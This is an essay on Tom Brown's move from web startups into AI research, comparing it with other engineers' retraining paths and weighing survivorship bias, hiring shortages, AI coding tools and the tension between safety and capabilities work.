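South Park Commons published Brown's essay for people who were nervous about starting over, and its lesson is mostly about having the courage to do it. Y Combinator's Lightcone episode instead presents his startup years as the real training. In InfoCaptor's transcript, the hosts begin by asking how someone gets from a first startup job to co-founding Anthropic, and one remarks that big technology companies only teach people to work at big technology companies. The episode breaks partway through for an announcement that Y Combinator is taking applications.

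At the end the hosts asked what Brown would tell his younger self, and mentioned students who were unsure whether to stay in college. He recommended taking more risks and working on things that would impress your friends or make an idealised version of yourself proud. A host took this to mean that degrees and jobs at famous companies no longer matter, and Brown agreed.

Brown's history fits this advice only in part. His friends thought his plan to go into AI was weird and bad, so if he had tried to impress them he would have founded another startup. But he went back to MIT after his first startup, and the degree is unlikely to have hurt him later. He also took a fairly small risk. Three months of contract work had paid for six months of study, and if OpenAI had turned him down he could presumably have found another contract. The same six months would be a much bigger risk for an engineer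 with children, debts or a visa that depends on an employer.

Brown's five tips for Business Insider, from August 2025, were also meant for people starting now. In them he presumably recommended *How to Scale Your Model*, which explains how to run large language models across many chips, a topic his own study plan had left out. A machine-generated summary of the tips lists the book among the things he studied from, but it appeared years after he joined OpenAI.

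80,000 Hours has advised many engineers who want to work on AI safety, but it has made little use of Brown's story. The notes to the interview *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017) list Brown as a co-author of the human preferences paper. In the interview, Amodei advised that the most natural way into the field was a doctorate in machine learning.

Sixteen months later the advice had changed. In *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler, two engineers who had left doctoral programmes, argued that good programmers could enter the field much faster. Olsson, then Brown's colleague at Google Brain, called him "one of the more successful research engineers that I know". She credited his years at web startups, where the most important thing is how quickly a programmer can try something, see the result and try again. She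 said research code needs to be clear and quick to check, while code for a finished product needs exhaustive tests. A fast web programmer may therefore be better prepared for research than a careful one from a bank.

Olsson's remark takes up a few sentences of a very long conversation. She also wrote 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a step-by-step guide to go with the episode. The guide uses Ziegler as its case study and doesn't mention Brown.

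### Six weeks, six months, nine months

In January 2018 Ziegler was a strong programmer who knew only basic machine learning. He asked Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, what to learn, and Amodei sent him a colleague's list of about fifty key papers on reinforcement learning. Ziegler and a housemate got through 20 to 30 of them in about six weeks, spending an hour and a half reading each paper and half an hour discussing it, for a total of 40 to 60 hours.

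They spent most of their time rebuilding a handful of the algorithms and getting them to work, first on very easy problems and then on Atari games. Each algorithm took from two to ten days. They lost a week to one bug. Their program included a bonus for keeping the agent's choices varied, but the choices kept narrowing. When they turned the bonus all the way up and saw no effect, they realised that it was not connected to the learning. A function in their ML software had been silently dropping part of the calculation.

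Ziegler's six weeks and Brown's six months are closer in hours than in calendar time. At forty hours a week, Ziegler would have put in 240 hours. He said they worked twelve hours a day in some of the weeks, and doing that every day would have brought his total to about 500. Brown's six months come to roughly 1,000 hours if he studied full time. Olsson's guide gives a minimum of 200 hours for learning to implement and debug ML programs, after the basics, with a warning that people with less experience will probably need more.

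| Person | Time spent retraining | What they already had | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | Six months | A master's degree from MIT and about five years in startups | A close friend, Brockman |
| Ziegler | About six weeks | A computer science degree from MIT, research experience and a doctoral place at Stanford | Advice from Amodei |
| Brockman | Nine months | Experience as Stripe's chief technology officer | He had co-founded it |
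| Olsson | None before an evening trial project | Two majors from MIT and three years of a neuroscience doctorate | She knew Brockman slightly |

These periods prepared people for different jobs. Brown's first project at OpenAI needed almost no machine learning. Ziegler practised almost nothing but writing ML code because his interview required it and his job involved ML work from the start. Brockman already had his job when he retrained, so he had no interview to pass. Olsson joined as a software engineer and learned on the job.

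Ziegler's study was much more targeted than Brown's. He knew which team he wanted to join and practised what its interviewers would ask him to do. Brown worked through general courses, mostly on images, and then joined a laboratory that was working on games. Olsson recommended replacing goals like "learn reinforcement learning" with specific ones, like getting a particular algorithm to play Atari, because a learner can tell whether they have reached them. She also thought people should send their plan to somebody on the team before starting, and expected that much of the plan would prove unnecessary. Brown did something like this when he wrote to Brockman and got help from Abbeel.

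Ziegler cautioned that his knowledge was "pretty shaky" after the six weeks and that he had got through his interviews despite gaps in some of the basics. He expected most people to need longer, and said few people had tried it.

### What the successes leave out

All four people in the table went to MIT, and three of them got into OpenAI with help from someone senior there. An MIT degree may not be necessary, but four people who shared a university and a few acquaintances are a poor sample of software engineers.

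Survivorship bias is the error of judging a path only by those who succeeded on it. Wiblin raised the problem during the interview, saying that he was "just sampling from the top". Suppose that 200 engineers follow Brown's study plan and ten of them get jobs at a laboratory. An interviewer who talks only to those ten will learn that they all read *Linear Algebra Done Right*, but not that the 190 who failed read it too. Now suppose that 20 of the 200 had a friend at a laboratory, and that eight of these got jobs, against two of the other 180. Having a friend there would then have raised the chance of success from about 1% to 40%, but the interviewer could not work this out from the ten success stories. These numbers are invented, and no real ones exist because nobody counted the web developers who took six months off in 2015 to study machine learning and then went back to web development.

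There is a little evidence about engineers who tried the move and did not succeed. Ziegler knew of a couple of good software engineers who did trials with OpenAI's safety team and found machine learning too much of a pain. One of them went to work for MIRI. Brockman's estimate that about half of engineers succeed in the field is more systematic, but he was presumably thinking of engineers he had seen at work, most of whom had already passed an interview. The chance for an engineer still studying at home must be lower.

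Olsson was more optimistic. Asked what fraction of software developers could make a similar move, she went "out on a limb" and said most. She thought the main obstacle was finding the time and money to retrain, and she suggested that people without savings ask their managers to let them apply machine learning in their current jobs. But she was estimating how many people could do the work, and far fewer could get hired to do it. She also stressed luck. OpenAI was hiring software engineers in the spring of 2016, when she was ready to leave her doctorate, and she said it would not have been if she had quit in a different year.

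Brown had the same luck around the same time. The field was tiny, so there were few jobs but also few applicants. Even in July 2017, OpenAI had only about 55 staff, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. An engineer could write to one of the founders and get a reply.

### Scarce engineers and crowded courses

The case for trying anyway is that laboratories have been short of good engineers. Jones (2021), in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, wrote that a shortage of them limited Anthropic's safety work and that several other safety organisations felt the same. He attributed the shortage to GPT-3. Before it, people could mostly only predict what might go wrong with powerful AI, but afterwards they could run experiments on a real system. The software for those experiments ran from hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code, and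 few people in AI safety had the skills to manage projects of that size.

Jones said that any engineer who could write a substantial pull request for a major ML library (a proposed change to the shared code that its maintainers might accept) should apply at once. He was recruiting for Anthropic, so he had a reason to encourage people, but a company doesn't gain much from advertising for skills it already has in abundance. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to Olsson's guide saying that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than in 2018.

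The replies to Jones's post give a different picture. Redwood Research, a nonprofit safety laboratory, had just received 500 applications for 30 places on an ML training course, and had told applicants that it was turning away many who seemed "very promising and competent". A self-taught web programmer described spending four frustrating years trying to find a way in. An experienced engineer raising a child could only work part time and remotely, and someone in Ukraine also asked about remote work. Anthropic sponsored visas but required people to work in person.

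Both pictures are probably accurate. Laboratories were short of engineers who could be useful almost immediately, and had a large surplus of people who might become useful with training. Training was also scarce. Olsson said in 2018 that her team at Google could do plenty more if it had more people able to mentor. Brown's experience with distributed systems made him useful almost immediately. An engineer who had studied the same textbooks but had only two years of ordinary web work would have been in a much weaker position.

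Figures from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, suggest that moving into the field is at least not very rare. Of 342 participants in its course, 18 worked in AI safety beforehand and 123 did afterwards, a rise from about 5% to 36%. These data are better than a handful of interviews because they include people who didn't make the move. But people who sign up for such a course are usually already trying to change careers, and some of the additional 105 would have done so without BlueDot. A fair test would compare participants with similar applicants who didn't get a place. AI safety also includes policy and administration, so the figures do not show an engineer's chances of getting a research job.

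### The same move in 2026

Brown said in 2025 that his study plan was no longer the right one. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, a later guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a deep understanding of transformers, which did not exist when Brown was studying, and ARENA, a ready-made curriculum for safety engineers. It also lists Inspect, a tool for testing what models do, and TransformerLens, a tool for examining the calculations inside them. Linear algebra is still essential. A beginner now has a much clearer path than Brown had, but other applicants have the same advantage.

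The larger change is that AI now writes code. Brown gave an early example on the Lightcone. A friend wanted to modify a program but had only the compiled version, which people cannot read. In ten minutes, Claude turned it into readable C code with sensible variable names, a job she thought would have taken her three days. Brown still compared Claude to a junior engineer who needed a lot of supervision and was bad at knowing what to work on.

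That was in August 2025. The following April, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, as saying that "coding is practically solved" and that the job title "software engineer" would start to disappear. Cherny has a product to sell, but people at Anthropic are also well placed to know how much code their engineers still write. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, saw only possible weakness in graduate hiring in some industries. He advises people to avoid "rote programming", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Anthropic billionaire cofounder Jack Clark studied literature, not code*.

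In 2018, Olsson divided the skills this work requires into ordinary software engineering, implementing ML algorithms, choosing research directions, and theory. Coding tools have taken over more of the work in ordinary software engineering, where Brown started, and in implementing algorithms than in the other two. Connecting StarCraft to a learning program is a well-defined software project, and a laboratory would now probably give much of it to an AI agent supervised by someone who already knew what the researchers needed.

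Ziegler's preparation has lost some of its value for the same reason. An AI can quickly reimplement a well-known algorithm from a paper, so a working copy no longer proves much about the applicant. Reimplementing one may still be a good way to learn if the learner does the debugging. Someone who asks an AI to find the disconnected bonus will soon have a working program but will not have learned how to look for the next fault.

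Judgement about which experiment to run and whether to believe the result remains scarce. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* lists research management, operations and evaluations as the skills most in demand, and says good research taste takes a long time to build. People usually build it by doing research with someone who already has it. Brown did this at OpenAI and Google Brain, after a job that required little research taste. If AI takes over the simpler jobs, newcomers will have to show some judgement before they get their first chance to develop it at work.

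Some laboratories may still risk hiring unusual beginners. In November 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown advised promising students to join AI laboratories before finishing their degrees, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*. He said people hired this way had performed exceptionally well. Survivorship bias affects this advice too, since laboratories hire students without degrees only if the students already look exceptional.

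### Joining for safety, working on capabilities

Another objection is that engineers who follow Brown because they are worried about AI may end up making it more powerful. Brown's own career is an example. Some of his early papers dealt with safety, but he is best known for GPT-3, which is capabilities work.

Part of the appeal is economic. The notes to Amodei's 2017 interview say that even for listeners who decide against safety work, "the exit opportunities from ML are excellent." That is reassuring for somebody worried about wasting six months, but it also means that safety advice trains engineers for the companies speeding AI up, which is a problem for anyone who wants to slow it down. 80,000 Hours acknowledged this problem in Olsson's guide, which suggests other research engineering jobs for gaining experience but links to an article on how working at a leading AI laboratory might cause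 harm.

Ziegler thought an organisation benefits from having people throughout it who care about safety, because they help the safety team to be taken seriously. But he considered direct safety work significantly more valuable. Olsson was blunter about people who join a laboratory hoping to be a good influence: "simply standing nearby and caring is not going to have any particular impact". She thought somebody who became an expert in how organisations make safe decisions, and then rose to a position of power, could do a lot of good. She also saw nothing wrong with doing unrelated work to build skills, as long as people did not persuade themselves that it was already helping.

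Jones's account of GPT-3 provides a better defence of Brown's choices. If safety research needed a capable language model to experiment on, the people who built one made that research possible. But GPT-3 also gave other laboratories a reason to build something larger, which may have left safety researchers with less time to use what they learned. A commenter on Jones's post asked why anyone should expect such work to reduce risk overall, given the argument that OpenAI had increased it. People tend to side with Jones if they think safety research depends more on access to advanced models than on time, and with the commenter if they think the reverse.

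Safety research is also hard to separate from work that advances AI. Amodei said in 2017 that his safety research might speed up AI progress a little, though he thought the effect was probably minor. He may have underestimated it. Learning from human preferences began as a way to make AI do what people want, and companies later used it to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT, which brought large amounts of money and many users into the industry.

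The shortage of engineers makes their choice of project matter more. Ziegler believed that without him, OpenAI's safety team would have had one fewer research engineer for at least six months. If so, his joining made a real difference. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who can train a model across thousands of GPUs. If few people could have done Brown's work on GPT-3, he deserves more of both the credit for what it made possible and the responsibility for whatever it hastened.
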